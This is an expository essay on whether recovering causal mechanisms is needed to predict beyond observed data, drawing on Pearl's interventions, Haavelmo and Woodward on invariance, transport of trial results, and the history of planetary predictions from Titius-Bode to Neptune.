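# Causal models and predictive models: must the generating principles be recovered to predict outside the observed data?

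## What separates a causal model from a predictive one?

A predictive model gives the expected outcome for observed inputs, whatever produced the association between them. An insurer can use one to set premiums by a driver's age and postcode, whether or not postcodes have anything to do with the causes of accidents. A causal model also gives the outcome to expect if someone changed one of the variables from outside. A transport ministry needs a causal model to estimate how many accidents a lower speed limit would prevent, because the accident records describe roads before the change.

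Many scientists and philosophers hold that causal models have a further advantage. A causal model tries to capture the generating principle, a loose term for the mechanism or law that produces the data. If that principle still operates when circumstances change, the model should still work where a summary of past regularities fails. This argument is old and a good deal of physics supports it, but people have also made many successful predictions without knowing the mechanism. How much of the generating principle a prediction needs depends partly on what these terms mean, and statisticians, philosophers and physicists have not always used them in the same way.

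### Observing a value and setting it

Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of an outcome Y among the cases in which a variable X happens to have the value x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl added the notation P(Y | do(X = x)), which *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines as the probability of Y if someone set X to x across the whole population. Setting a variable in this way is called an intervention. A predictive model gives only the first probability, while a causal model also gives the second.

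The usual example is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Richard Jeffrey. A drop in air pressure makes the barometer fall and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. Suppose the pressure at a weather station is low on 20% of days. The barometer reads low on 95% of low-pressure days and on 5% of other days. Storms follow on 70% of low-pressure days and on 10% of other days.

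In 1,000 days, the station then has 200 days of low pressure. The dial reads low on 190 of them, and a storm follows on 133 of those 190. On the other 800 days, the dial reads low 40 times, and a storm follows 4 of those readings. In total, a storm follows 137 of the 230 low readings. The dial is a good predictor because the probability of a storm is about 0.60 after a low reading and about 0.11 after a normal one.

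Now suppose someone turns the needle to "low" by hand every morning. This doesn't change the pressure, so the 1,000 days still bring 220 storms, and the probability of a storm is 0.22. In symbols, P(storm | dial low) is about 0.60 and P(storm | do(dial low)) is 0.22. A variable like the dial, which helps predict an outcome without causing it, is called a proxy.

The gap between the two numbers comes from a single factor. The joint probability of a pressure p, a reading d and a storm outcome s is P(p) × P(d | p) × P(s | p). Turning the needle by hand removes the middle factor, because the reading no longer depends on the pressure, and leaves the other two unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) expresses the same idea with equations: an intervention on a variable replaces the equation for that variable and leaves the others unchanged. Its example is a gas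 grill on which the flame equals the gas level times the state of the igniter. A cook who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match overrides that equation, but the meat still cooks according to the flame and the gas knob stays where it was.

Observing a variable and setting it sometimes lead to the same prediction. In this example, nothing influences both the air pressure and the storms, so a storm would follow with probability 0.70 whether the pressure fell naturally or someone lowered the pressure itself.

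Someone who has measured the pressure can see all this, but suppose the record holds only dial readings and storms. Of every 1,000 days, 137 have a low reading and a storm, 93 have a low reading and no storm, 83 have a storm without a low reading, and 687 have neither. Three causal models reproduce these counts exactly.

| Causal model | Storm, when the dial happens to read low | Storm, when someone forces the dial low | Low reading, when something forces a storm |
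|---|---|---|---|
| The dial causes the storm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| The storm moves the dial | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Pressure drives both | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Loftus (2024), in *Position*, uses the same three arrangements of arrows to make the general point that models with equal predictive accuracy can disagree completely about what an intervention would do. The dial falls before the storm arrives, which rules out the model in which the storm moves the dial, but not the one in which the dial causes the storm. To reject that one, someone has to move the dial by hand on some days and watch the weather, or use outside knowledge, such as how a barometer works. Papineau (1978) observed of the same case that rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen, and that an account of causes as regular succession has trouble distinguishing the drop in pressure,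 which causes the rain, from the barometer's fall, which doesn't.

More observations of the same kind do not help. Pearl argues that a probability distribution does not specify how it would change if outside conditions changed, so any causal conclusion drawn from observational data rests on a causal assumption that the data cannot test. He contrasts such assumptions with prior guesses about the size of a quantity, which matter less as the sample grows. A wrong assumption about the direction of a cause does as much damage in a large sample as in a small one. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives an example in which students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest marks. Aptitude affects both the hours and the marks, so no number of such records would justify advising struggling students to work less.

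Writers differ over how much more a causal model must contain than a predictive one. Lange and Kording require only that the model treat an agent's interventions as distinct from observations, and they regard causality as fundamentally about agency. Philosophers with similar views have worried about tying causes to human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* treats a theory built on free action as inadequate and prefers one built on interventions. In the philosopher James Woodward's version, an intervention is any process that sets a variable independently of the other variables in the model, so a lightning strike or a coin toss would qualify as well as a human action. Lange and Kording's looser definition is enough for prediction.

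### Effects, mechanisms and laws

People who talk about recovering the generating principle may mean the effect of an intervention, a mechanism made of parts, or a governing law. A model can represent any one of these without the others.

A randomised trial can measure the effect of a blood pressure drug even if the experimenters have no idea how the drug works. They decide at random who takes the drug and who takes a placebo, so education, insurance and everything else that normally influences who takes medicine no longer does so. The difference between the groups is the effect of taking the drug. Causal models of the sort described above, with variables and arrows, need only information about effects like this one, not how those effects come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causal Models* describes them as resting on a broadly difference-making notion of cause, as opposed to accounts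 that treat a cause as a physical process or a mechanism.

A mechanism is an arrangement of parts that produces the behaviour. In a common type of barometer, air pressure squeezes a sealed metal capsule, which moves a needle through a train of levers. Anyone who knows this can explain, without an experiment, why turning the needle does not change the weather. But knowing the parts is not always enough to predict the size of an effect, or even its direction. A pharmacologist may know that a drug relaxes blood vessel walls and still be unsure how far a patient's blood pressure will fall, because the heart may beat faster in response.

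A governing law is a relation that holds among quantities over a wide range of conditions. For a weight swinging without friction on a light rigid rod, the law is d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical, L the length of the rod and g the strength of gravity. The equation determines the motion for every length and starting angle without explaining what gravity is. It also does not specify which quantities cause others to change. When the swings are small, the law gives the period as T₀ = 2π√(L/g). This formula can be rearranged to give the length in terms of the period, even though lengthening the rod slows the swing and slowing the swing does not lengthen the rod.

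Galileo concluded from observation that a pendulum takes the same time over a wide swing as over a narrow one. His rule summarises the pendulum's behaviour but leaves out what produces it. Physicists call this kind of formula a phenomenological model. The rule is wrong for wide swings, so it is a convenient test of what happens when someone applies a good summary beyond the observations behind it.

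### Four ways of being outside the data

"Outside the data" covers four different situations, and a model can do well in one and badly in another. Each involves a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was fitted and those in which it is used.

The mildest change is a new mix of familiar cases. In a calm season, for example, the pressure at the weather station might be low on 5% of days instead of 20%, while the dial is as accurate as before and storms follow low and normal pressure as often as before. Over 2,000 days, the dial would read low on 95 of the 100 low-pressure days and, falsely, on 95 of the 1,900 others. The probability of a storm after a low reading would drop from 0.60 to 0.40. A forecaster who learned the new share of low-pressure days could correct for this by reweighting the old record, without a theory of storms, provided the dial's accuracy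 and the storm rate for each kind of day stayed the same.

A model can also meet values beyond the observed range, and here the pendulum is instructive. The formula T₀ = 2π√(L/g) leaves out the width of the swing. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, quote a correction that Bernoulli found in 1749, which multiplies the period by 1 + θ₀²/16, with the starting angle θ₀ in radians. At 10 degrees that comes to an increase of about 0.2%. At larger angles the correction is itself too small and one has to go back to the full equation, whose solution contains an integral that a computer must evaluate numerically. Graber-Mitchell (2018), in *Finding the period of a simple pendulum*, did this for a pendulum with a small-swing period of exactly 2 seconds. The true period is 2.08 seconds at 45 degrees, 2.19 at 67.5 degrees and 2.36 at 90 degrees, which is 18% longer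 than the formula gives. (Lima and Arun put the error at 15.3% because they measure it against the exact period.)

How much an error matters depends on how the prediction is used. A 4% error in the period at 45 degrees is small for a single swing, but Graber-Mitchell points out that after about 13 swings the predicted pendulum is half a period out of step with the real one.

The full equation covers a far wider range than the formula. Lima and Arun hung a 0.4-kilogram lead cylinder on 1.5 metres of sewing thread, timed its swings with a laser beam, and found that the periods stayed close to the exact curve all the way to 90 degrees. Beyond that angle, a thread can't hold the weight on its circular path, so the equation, which assumes a rigid rod, no longer describes the apparatus. The equation therefore has conditions too, and someone has to know whether a particular pendulum meets them.

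An intervention differs from both of these cases. When someone forces the dial low, the weather can be ordinary, and every reading and pressure can be one the station has recorded many times. The prediction still fails because the reading came about in a new way.

Lastly, someone may apply the model to a different system. A barometer carried up a mountain without being reset will read low every day, because air pressure falls with height. A low reading then no longer helps predict storms, and if the mountain has the same weather as the station below, a storm follows 22% of the time. A pendulum on the Moon takes about two and a half times as long to swing as the same pendulum on Earth. The formula that includes g predicts this correctly given the Moon's gravity, but a formula fitted on Earth to length alone does not.

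### Why a good fit settles none of them

Timing narrow pendulum swings with a stopwatch would not reveal any error in the small-angle formula. Over ten 10-degree swings of a two-second pendulum, the formula underestimates the total time by about 0.04 seconds, well below the human reaction time of about 0.2 seconds given by Lima and Arun. The measurements therefore fit a period that stays constant at every angle as well as they fit the true curve, where the period is 18% longer at 90 degrees than for very small swings. They also fit any other curve that is nearly flat up to 10 degrees.

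Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it is normal in larger problems. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same facts. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) considers an analyst who wants the best five of 30 variables for a linear equation. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of them usually fit within 1% of the best. Breiman sketches three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions, all with about the same error on test cases. Models that fit the observed data about equally well can still make different predictions outside it.

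The usual safeguard against a deceptive fit is to hold back part of the data and test the model on it. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it doesn't show how the model will do in the four situations above, because the held-back cases come from the same source as the rest. A forecaster who tests the barometer rule on next year's readings from the same station, in the same climate, with nobody touching the needle, will find 0.60 again. Breiman notes that the theory of these methods assumes all the data are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A changed mix, a wider range, an intervention and a new system each break that assumption.

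The difficulty is much older than statistics. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies concluding that bread will nourish us tomorrow because it always has. Logic does not, because bread could stop nourishing us without contradiction. Experience does not either, because relying on the past success of such conclusions already assumes that the future will resemble the past. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem by asking in which respect the future should resemble the past. He called a thing "grue" if somebody examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Everyone prefers "green", but the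 observations alone do not justify that preference.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning methods in the 1990s, is mathematically related to these arguments. Suppose three yes-or-no questions describe every case, so only eight kinds of case exist, and a learner has seen the yes-or-no outcome for five of them. The other three outcomes have eight possible combinations. If these are equally likely, any prediction method gets one and a half of the three outcomes right on average. A careful statistician would do no better than someone who flips a coin or predicts the reverse of every pattern. Wolpert proved more generally that every learning method has the same expected error on unseen cases when averaged evenly over all possible relations between inputs and outcomes.

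In the actual world the possibilities are not equally likely, so the theorem does not rule out learning. It does mean that success beyond the data depends on an assumption that fits the world. Such an assumption can come from a generating principle, but it can also be simpler: that nearby inputs have similar outcomes, that next week will be much like this week, or that a method which worked on similar problems will work on this one.

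Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, concludes from this common need for assumptions that causal inference is only a special case of prediction. In a medical study, he argues, researchers see how treated patients fared and want to know how untreated patients would have fared under treatment. They must carry a pattern from one group to another, as every user of a predictive model does, and causal methods mainly make the necessary assumptions explicit. He is right that the two problems have the same form. The barometer example also fits his description if the days when the needle is turned by hand are treated as a new population. The difficulty is choosing which pattern to carry over. If the forecaster assumes that storms will follow low readings as often as before, her prediction is 0.60. If she assumes that storms will follow low pressure as often as before, it is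 0.22. Both assume that a relation is stable, and choosing the correct assumption takes some knowledge of what produces storms. She needs a relation that stays the same when other parts of the system change, a property called invariance.

### Two cultures in statistics

Statisticians have argued over how much to concern themselves with the principle that generates their data. Breiman's paper is the best-known argument against doing so. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into responses, and divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data-modelling culture, 98% of the profession by his estimate, assume a particular random process inside the box, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts the responses well. Breiman complained that conclusions from a data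 model describe the model's mechanism, which may be a poor copy of nature's, and that the usual tests of fit seldom reveal the difference. In his simulation with seven input variables, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relation was extremely nonlinear. He thought predictive accuracy on new cases was a better check.

David Cox, one of the statisticians who replied to Breiman, granted that a black box can be the better choice when new situations are directly like the old, as in short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. But much prediction, he wrote, is "under quite different conditions from the data". His examples were how the epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease would develop in Britain and what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. He thought such predictions became more and more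 tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted the passage in his rejoinder and added, "I agree." When another critic warned that conditions change after a model is tested, Breiman answered that a model accurate in one context needs new data from the next. That works when the mix of cases changes, but not for an intervention nobody has tried, because there are no data on it to collect.

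Breiman and Cox therefore disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests, and largely about how many of the interesting problems are of Cox's kind. Breiman's division also differs from the one between causal and predictive models. A regression of storms on dial readings, with a carefully specified random error, belongs to the data-modelling culture and still gives 0.60 when someone has turned the dial by hand.

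Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) distinguishes the two kinds of modelling by purpose. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal theories, and predictive modelling uses them to predict new observations. In much of social science, she argued, researchers fit ordinary regressions to observational data, rely on theory to interpret the results as causal, and then assume, usually without checking, that a model that explains well must also predict well. Among 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals, she and a colleague found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, only seven of which tested them properly. The assumption can also fail in principle, because a "wrong" model can sometimes predict better than the correct one.

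## Why would a mechanism hold where a correlation breaks?

A forecaster whose barometer may be faulty needs a relation that still holds when the dial is wrong. People who favour causal models expect mechanisms to provide such relations. They start from the idea that a system consists of separate relations. The weather station has three: how often the pressure is low, how the dial responds to pressure, and how storms respond to pressure. A change usually alters some of these and leaves the others alone. A worn spring in the barometer, for instance, affects the readings but not the storms.

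The link between the dial and the storms mixes all three relations:

P(storm | dial low) = Σₚ P(p) P(dial low | p) P(storm | p) ÷ Σₚ P(p) P(dial low | p)

Σₚ adds the terms for low and normal pressure. Every relation at the station appears in the formula, so a change in any of them can change the answer. The probability of a storm on a low-pressure day is only one part of the formula, and it changes only if storms start to respond differently to pressure. With the station's earlier figures, the two probabilities are as follows.

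| What changes | Storm, after a low dial reading | Storm, after low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Pressure is low on 5% of days, down from 20% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| A worn dial reads low on 20% of normal-pressure days, up from 5% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Someone turns the needle to "low" every morning | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Storms follow 35% of low-pressure days, down from 70% | 0.31 | 0.35 |

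Every change breaks the barometer rule, and only the last one affects the relation between pressure and storms. A mechanism can therefore fail too, but fewer changes break it. How much that helps depends on which changes actually happen.

### Autonomy and invariance

The economist Trygve Haavelmo made this argument in a 1944 monograph and called the property autonomy. He imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording the top speed for each throttle position. The record might be accurate enough to drive the car at any chosen speed. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, quotes Haavelmo's warning that such a relation "might break down at any time", because it depends on every working part staying the same. The laws of thermodynamics have far more autonomy with respect to the car, because they describe how some parts work regardless of what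 happens in the others.

Haavelmo considered all the structures an economy might plausibly have and defined a relation's autonomy by the size of the class of structures in which it holds. The validity of a relation derived by combining several others depends on all of them, so it cannot have more autonomy than any one of them. The rule linking the dial to storms is derived in this way.

His economic example shows that relying on such a relation can even lead a policymaker to expect the opposite of what happens. In a simple model, prices rise when banks lend more than people save, which happens when the interest rate is too low. Suppose that banks, to protect their reserves, keep raising the rate for as long as lending exceeds saving. Interest rates and prices will then rise together in the records. A government might conclude that higher rates cause higher prices. If it then ordered a rate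 above the level at which lending matches saving, prices would fall. The correlation depended on the banks' habit, which the order replaces. Robert Lucas later made a similar argument against the models that economists used to evaluate policy.

About twenty years after his monograph, Haavelmo made the point about a single equation, y = βx. According to the discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he suggested that what stays the same might be β rather than the expected value of y for a given x. A colleague found this unclear and asked what βx could give, if not that expected value.

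Suppose y = 2x + u, where u is everything else that affects y, and in the past u has averaged one unit higher for each extra unit of x. In the past data, the expected value of y then rises by 3 for each extra unit of x. If a new policy sets x by a rule unrelated to u, the expected value of y rises by only 2, because the policy removes the link between x and u but leaves the effect of x on y unchanged. If x and u had been unrelated all along, the past data would also have shown a rise of 2, and the correlation would have held under the new policy.

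Woodward points out that stability alone does not distinguish a cause from an accident. The correlation between barometer readings and storms would still hold if Mars were in a different position or China had different leaders, and so would the generalisation that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. Woodward therefore asks whether a relation holds when someone intervenes on the variables in it. Slipping a penny into Clinton's pocket does not turn it into a dime, and turning a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather. Heating a gas in a sealed container, however, raises its pressure, as the ideal gas law implies.

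A relation that passes this test can still fail when conditions change. Pressing a car's pedal changes its speed, so Haavelmo's throttle relation passes, but a hill, a headwind or clean spark plugs would alter it. The ideal gas law holds when the molecules are far apart. Van der Waals's equation corrects for the size of the molecules and their attraction to one another. It holds there too, and in some conditions where the ideal law fails, so Woodward counts it as more invariant.

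In many pairs of relations, each holds under some changes that break the other, so researchers in each field have to decide which changes matter. Physicists expect a fundamental law to hold everywhere and at all times. Microeconomists want relations that hold when prices and information change, and do not worry that brain surgery on the people involved might disrupt those relations. Woodward later developed the account in a 2003 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his account as an alternative to Pearl's.

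### Independent mechanisms

The machine-learning paper *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives the idea a probabilistic form, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, each variable's response to its causes is a separate module. Changing one module does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The paper traces the principle to Haavelmo and to Herbert Simon, who held that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

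Its example is the effect of altitude on temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Suppose that 30% of the Austrian stations and 60% of the Swiss ones are high up, and that in both countries 80% of high stations and 10% of low ones are cold. The probability that a cold station is high is then 0.77 in Austria and 0.92 in Switzerland. A model of how temperature depends on altitude, learned in Austria, can therefore be used in Switzerland with only the heights of the Swiss stations, which are on any map, while a model that predicts altitude from temperature would have to be re-estimated.

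The same paper adds the hypothesis that small shifts in conditions usually alter only a few mechanisms. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this a main argument for the efficiency of causal models. If one mechanism changes, the modeller can adapt that part and keep the others, whereas a model that splits the data up in a non-causal way needs refitting as a whole.

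If the hypothesis is right, changes in conditions can also reveal which variable causes the other. The Austrian data alone fit "altitude affects temperature" and "temperature affects altitude" equally well. With Swiss data added, the first account requires only the heights of the stations to change, while the second requires the share of cold stations and the effect of temperature on altitude to change together in exactly the right proportions. That is a good reason to prefer the first account, but it assumes that mechanisms tend to be stable, so a researcher who identifies mechanisms this way cannot then cite their stability as evidence for the hypothesis.

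### Looking inside the gearbox

So far, "mechanism" has meant a stable relation between variables. John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* argues for knowing the parts. It describes a box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams fit models to a huge record of crank and wheel movements, and the best model predicts the wheel's rotation almost perfectly. Two boxes, one with three gears and one with five, could produce the same record. A model of the input and output cannot distinguish them, but what Wentworth calls a gears-level model makes predictions about the inside of the box, which someone can check by opening it.

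Suppose the crank turns a gear with 40 teeth, which drives a gear with 30, which drives a gear with 20 on the wheel. The wheel turns 40/30 × 30/20 = 2 times as fast as the crank. The 30 cancels out, so no amount of data on the speeds of the crank and wheel would reveal the size of the middle gear. Now a mechanic replaces the wheel's gear with one that has 10 teeth. Someone who knows the gears can change the 20 to 10 and predict that the wheel will turn four times as fast as the crank, while a model fitted to the old speeds still predicts twice as fast.

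Wentworth's examples of change are a motor that turns the crank faster than any human hand could, and a switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears and that nobody has ever thrown. The switch supports his point well, because the observed data contain no sign of it. I find the motor less convincing. A flexible fitted model may go badly wrong at high speeds, but a simple rule like "the wheel turns twice as fast as the crank" would predict as well there as a full diagram of the gears. Neither would show whether the gears will slip or break at such speeds.

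Knowing a system's parts provides another way to test a model. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. In 1979, the physicist Edwin Jaynes considered how a die-maker might have cut the dice and inferred that one of the white die's three axes was slightly shorter than the others. If someone found the die, they could check this with calipers, without rolling it. Wentworth grants that a model can predict very well without representing the parts when data are abundant and nothing about the system changes.

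### Carrying an effect to a new population

In medicine and social policy, the thing that changes is often the population. Researchers run a randomised trial in one city and want to know what the treatment would do in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when the trial can answer that question. They call this transport. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group, and New York has an older population. Their formula is

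P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The star marks the new population, New York, and z is the age group. The formula averages the Los Angeles trial's results for each age group, P(y | do(x), z), weighting each by that group's share of New Yorkers, P*(z).

Average effects can also differ between populations. Suppose a treatment raises a health score by 2 points in the young and 10 points in the old. Where 80% of people are young, the average effect is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points. Where 30% are young, it is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 points. The average depends on the age mix, but the effect within each age group may be stable across populations.

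The formula assumes that people of the same age would respond the same way in both cities. If New Yorkers also differ in diet or in some inherited trait that alters their response, the answer will be wrong. The formula also assumes that the treatment does not affect z. If z is something like a blood marker that changes during treatment, the researchers need different weights.

It also matters whether z is the variable that shapes the response. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. In Los Angeles, where 80% of people are young, all the old people and a quarter of the young are proficient, so half of the proficient people are old. The treatment adds an average of 6 points among proficient people and 2 points among the others. In New York, 60% of people are proficient, compared with 40% in Los Angeles, so the formula gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 points.

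That answer is wrong under either of the obvious explanations. If New York has the same age distribution as Los Angeles and its young people learn the language sooner, the true effect is still 3.6. If New Yorkers learn the language at the same ages as people in Los Angeles, New York must have an older population, with about 53% young, and the true effect is 5.7. Data on proficiency cannot show which explanation is right. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transporting an effect depends on knowing how the populations came to differ, which is causal knowledge.

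They record this knowledge in a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal diagram with an extra marker pointing at each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two places. Leaving a variable unmarked means claiming that its mechanism is the same in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that takes any such diagram and finds a transport formula whenever one exists.

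Sometimes the available data can't determine a treatment's effect in a new population. Suppose New Yorkers of every age might respond differently from Los Angeles residents, for reasons nobody has measured, and the only New York data come from people who chose whether to take the treatment. Something hidden, such as general health, may have influenced both their choice and their outcome. Two causal models can then fit all the data from both cities and still give different effects for New York. If nothing hidden influenced both choice and outcome, the effect could be estimated from the New York records alone. If every mechanism might differ between the cities, the Los Angeles trial provides no information about the effect in New York.

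Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the researcher knows, at least roughly, where two populations differ, and they admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population. They argue that researchers already rely on such assumptions whenever they apply a result to another population, and usually leave them unstated.

### How stable are mechanisms in practice?

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested the assumption that a result will carry over to a new site after adjusting for differences in participants' recorded characteristics. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, mostly in psychology, for a total of 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. They treated one site as the source and another as the target, reweighted the source's participants to match the target's on variables such as age,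 gender, education, income and political views, and computed a range that should contain the target's result. The ranges missed that result too often. People with the same recorded characteristics responded differently at different sites, even though the laboratories had followed the same procedure as closely as they could. The paper also cites a study of American welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

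This suggests that the standard list of personal characteristics seldom makes the transport formula's assumption true. It doesn't refute the formula, which is guaranteed to be correct only when that assumption holds. More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues found in the same study that the unexplained difference between two sites was often no larger than the difference in their participants' recorded characteristics, when both were measured on a standard scale. Using this pattern, they computed ranges that contained the target result about as often as they should and were much narrower than worst-case ranges. The pattern is itself a regularity with no identified mechanism, and the researchers expect it only where laboratories try to run the same study. It might fail if one site recruited students and another recruited only middle-aged people.

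A relation can also be causal and still fail to hold when conditions change. In *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, Woodward contrasts shooting someone through the heart at close range, which would kill the victim in almost any circumstances, with dropping a piece of paper from a tall building. Dropping the paper does cause it to land on a particular spot, but it would have landed somewhere else if the wind or traffic had been slightly different. Woodward separates the question of whether X causes Y from the question of how far the relation would hold under other conditions, which is a matter of degree.

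Some correlations hold across more settings than some causal effects do. Koplik's spots, small white spots inside the cheek, usually appear a day or two before the measles rash. The virus produces both, and doctors in any country can use the spots to predict the rash even though the spots do not cause it. Measles does cause deaths, but it raises a child's chance of dying much more where children are malnourished and medical care is poor. A researcher who applied the size of that effect in a rich country to a poor one would make a larger error than one who applied the correlation between the spots and the rash.

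Defenders of mechanisms reply that the spots are a reliable sign because the virus acts on the body in much the same way everywhere, so a stable mechanism produces the stable correlation. The effect on deaths varies because it also depends on nutrition and care, and a model that included both would carry over better. When conditions change, such a model also shows which quantity to measure again. Under strict conditions, predictions based on an outcome's direct causes provably have the smallest worst-case error.

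This answer is reasonable, but it makes the general claim difficult to test. Whenever an effect fails to carry over, someone can say that the model left out a cause. Haavelmo accepted that any system of relations might follow from a deeper one with more autonomy. Pearl and Bareinboim's models assume from the start that each mechanism is stable, meaning that its function stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that causes are this stable in much of social life. The defenders' answer is most useful when somebody can name the missing cause and measure it in both places, as doctors can with nutrition. The laboratories in the replication projects had recorded the obvious candidates, but these were not enough to explain the results.

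## When did physics need the underlying law to predict something new?

Physicists have often had a formula that fitted the observations long before anyone knew the law behind it, so we can compare the formula's predictions with later predictions from the law. The orbits of the planets and the light from hydrogen are two well-documented cases. A formula for the spacing of the planets is a useful contrast because nobody has found a law behind it.

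### The spacing of the planets

In 1766, Johann Titius pointed out a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and the astronomer Johann Bode publicised it in 1772. In astronomical units, where 1 is the average distance between the Earth and the Sun, the Titius–Bode rule gives the distance as

0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury fits only if one drops the second term.

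| n | Body | Distance by the rule | Actual distance | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | before the rule |
| 0 | Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | before the rule |
| 1 | Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | before the rule |
| 2 | Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | before the rule |
| 3 | Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| 4 | Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | before the rule |
| 5 | Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | before the rule |
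| 6 | Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| 7 | Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

Uranus was found 2% from the distance the rule predicted. Bode then urged astronomers to look for the missing planet between Mars and Jupiter, and Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, now classed as a dwarf planet, about 1% from the predicted distance. These were real successes. The rule's distances nearly double at each step, so a planet placed at random beyond Saturn would come within 2% of one of them only about 6% of the time.

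The rule failed for Neptune, which it places 29% too far out. An astronomer in 1845 knew of eight bodies that fitted the rule, two of them discovered after it was proposed, and had no way of knowing that the ninth would not fit. Nobody knew what produced the pattern, so nobody could say under what conditions it should hold. *Exact Solutions of the Isothermal Lane–Emden Equation with Rotation* (2007) reports a general consensus that two centuries of work have produced no satisfactory physical basis for the rule, and that opinions differ on whether one exists. *Self-Organizing Systems in Planetary Physics* (2017) reached the same conclusion.

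The rule may reflect the stability of planetary systems. Planets that orbit too close together disturb each other until one of them leaves, so the systems that last have fairly regular gaps. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* tested how well randomly generated stable systems fit such rules and found some evidence for this idea. If stability is the explanation, we should expect only a rough regularity, and a miss of 29% is not surprising.

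### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law

Johannes Kepler's laws, from the early seventeenth century, also summarised observations. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the cube of its average distance a, divided by the square of its period T, is the same for every planet. Isaac Newton's law of gravity (1687) explains where that constant comes from. For a circular orbit, the planet's acceleration towards the Sun is 4π²a/T². Newton's law makes it GM/a², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant of nature. Setting the two equal gives

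a³/T² = GM/4π²

so the constant depends on the mass of the body at the centre. In astronomical units and years, it equals 1 for anything orbiting the Sun. Jupiter's moon Io orbits at 0.00282 units in 0.00484 years, which gives 0.00282³ ÷ 0.00484² = 0.00096. Jupiter therefore has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Kepler's laws contain no masses, and from the planets' orbits alone nobody could have used them to work out a period for Io. Newton's law applies to both systems and gives a new kind of quantity as well.

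Once astronomers had the masses, they could also calculate how far the planets would depart from Kepler's ellipses by pulling on one another. Halley's comet provided an early test. It had passed closest to the Sun in August 1531, October 1607 and September 1682, at intervals of just over 76 years and just under 75. Averaging these intervals would have put its next closest approach in March 1758. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut, helped by Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, calculated that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would make this orbit 618 days longer than the last, and so predicted mid-April 1759. The comet made its closest approach on 13 March 1759, a month before Clairaut's date and a year after the date from averaging. Even the average depended on Newton's methods, which Edmond Halley had used to work out the three paths and see that they belonged to one comet.

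The most famous success was the prediction of Neptune. In 1821, Alexis Bouvard compiled the observed positions of Uranus and found that it strayed from its calculated path. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each kept the law of gravity, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated that planet's position from the disturbances. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's prediction, as *The History of Astrometry* (2012) recounts.

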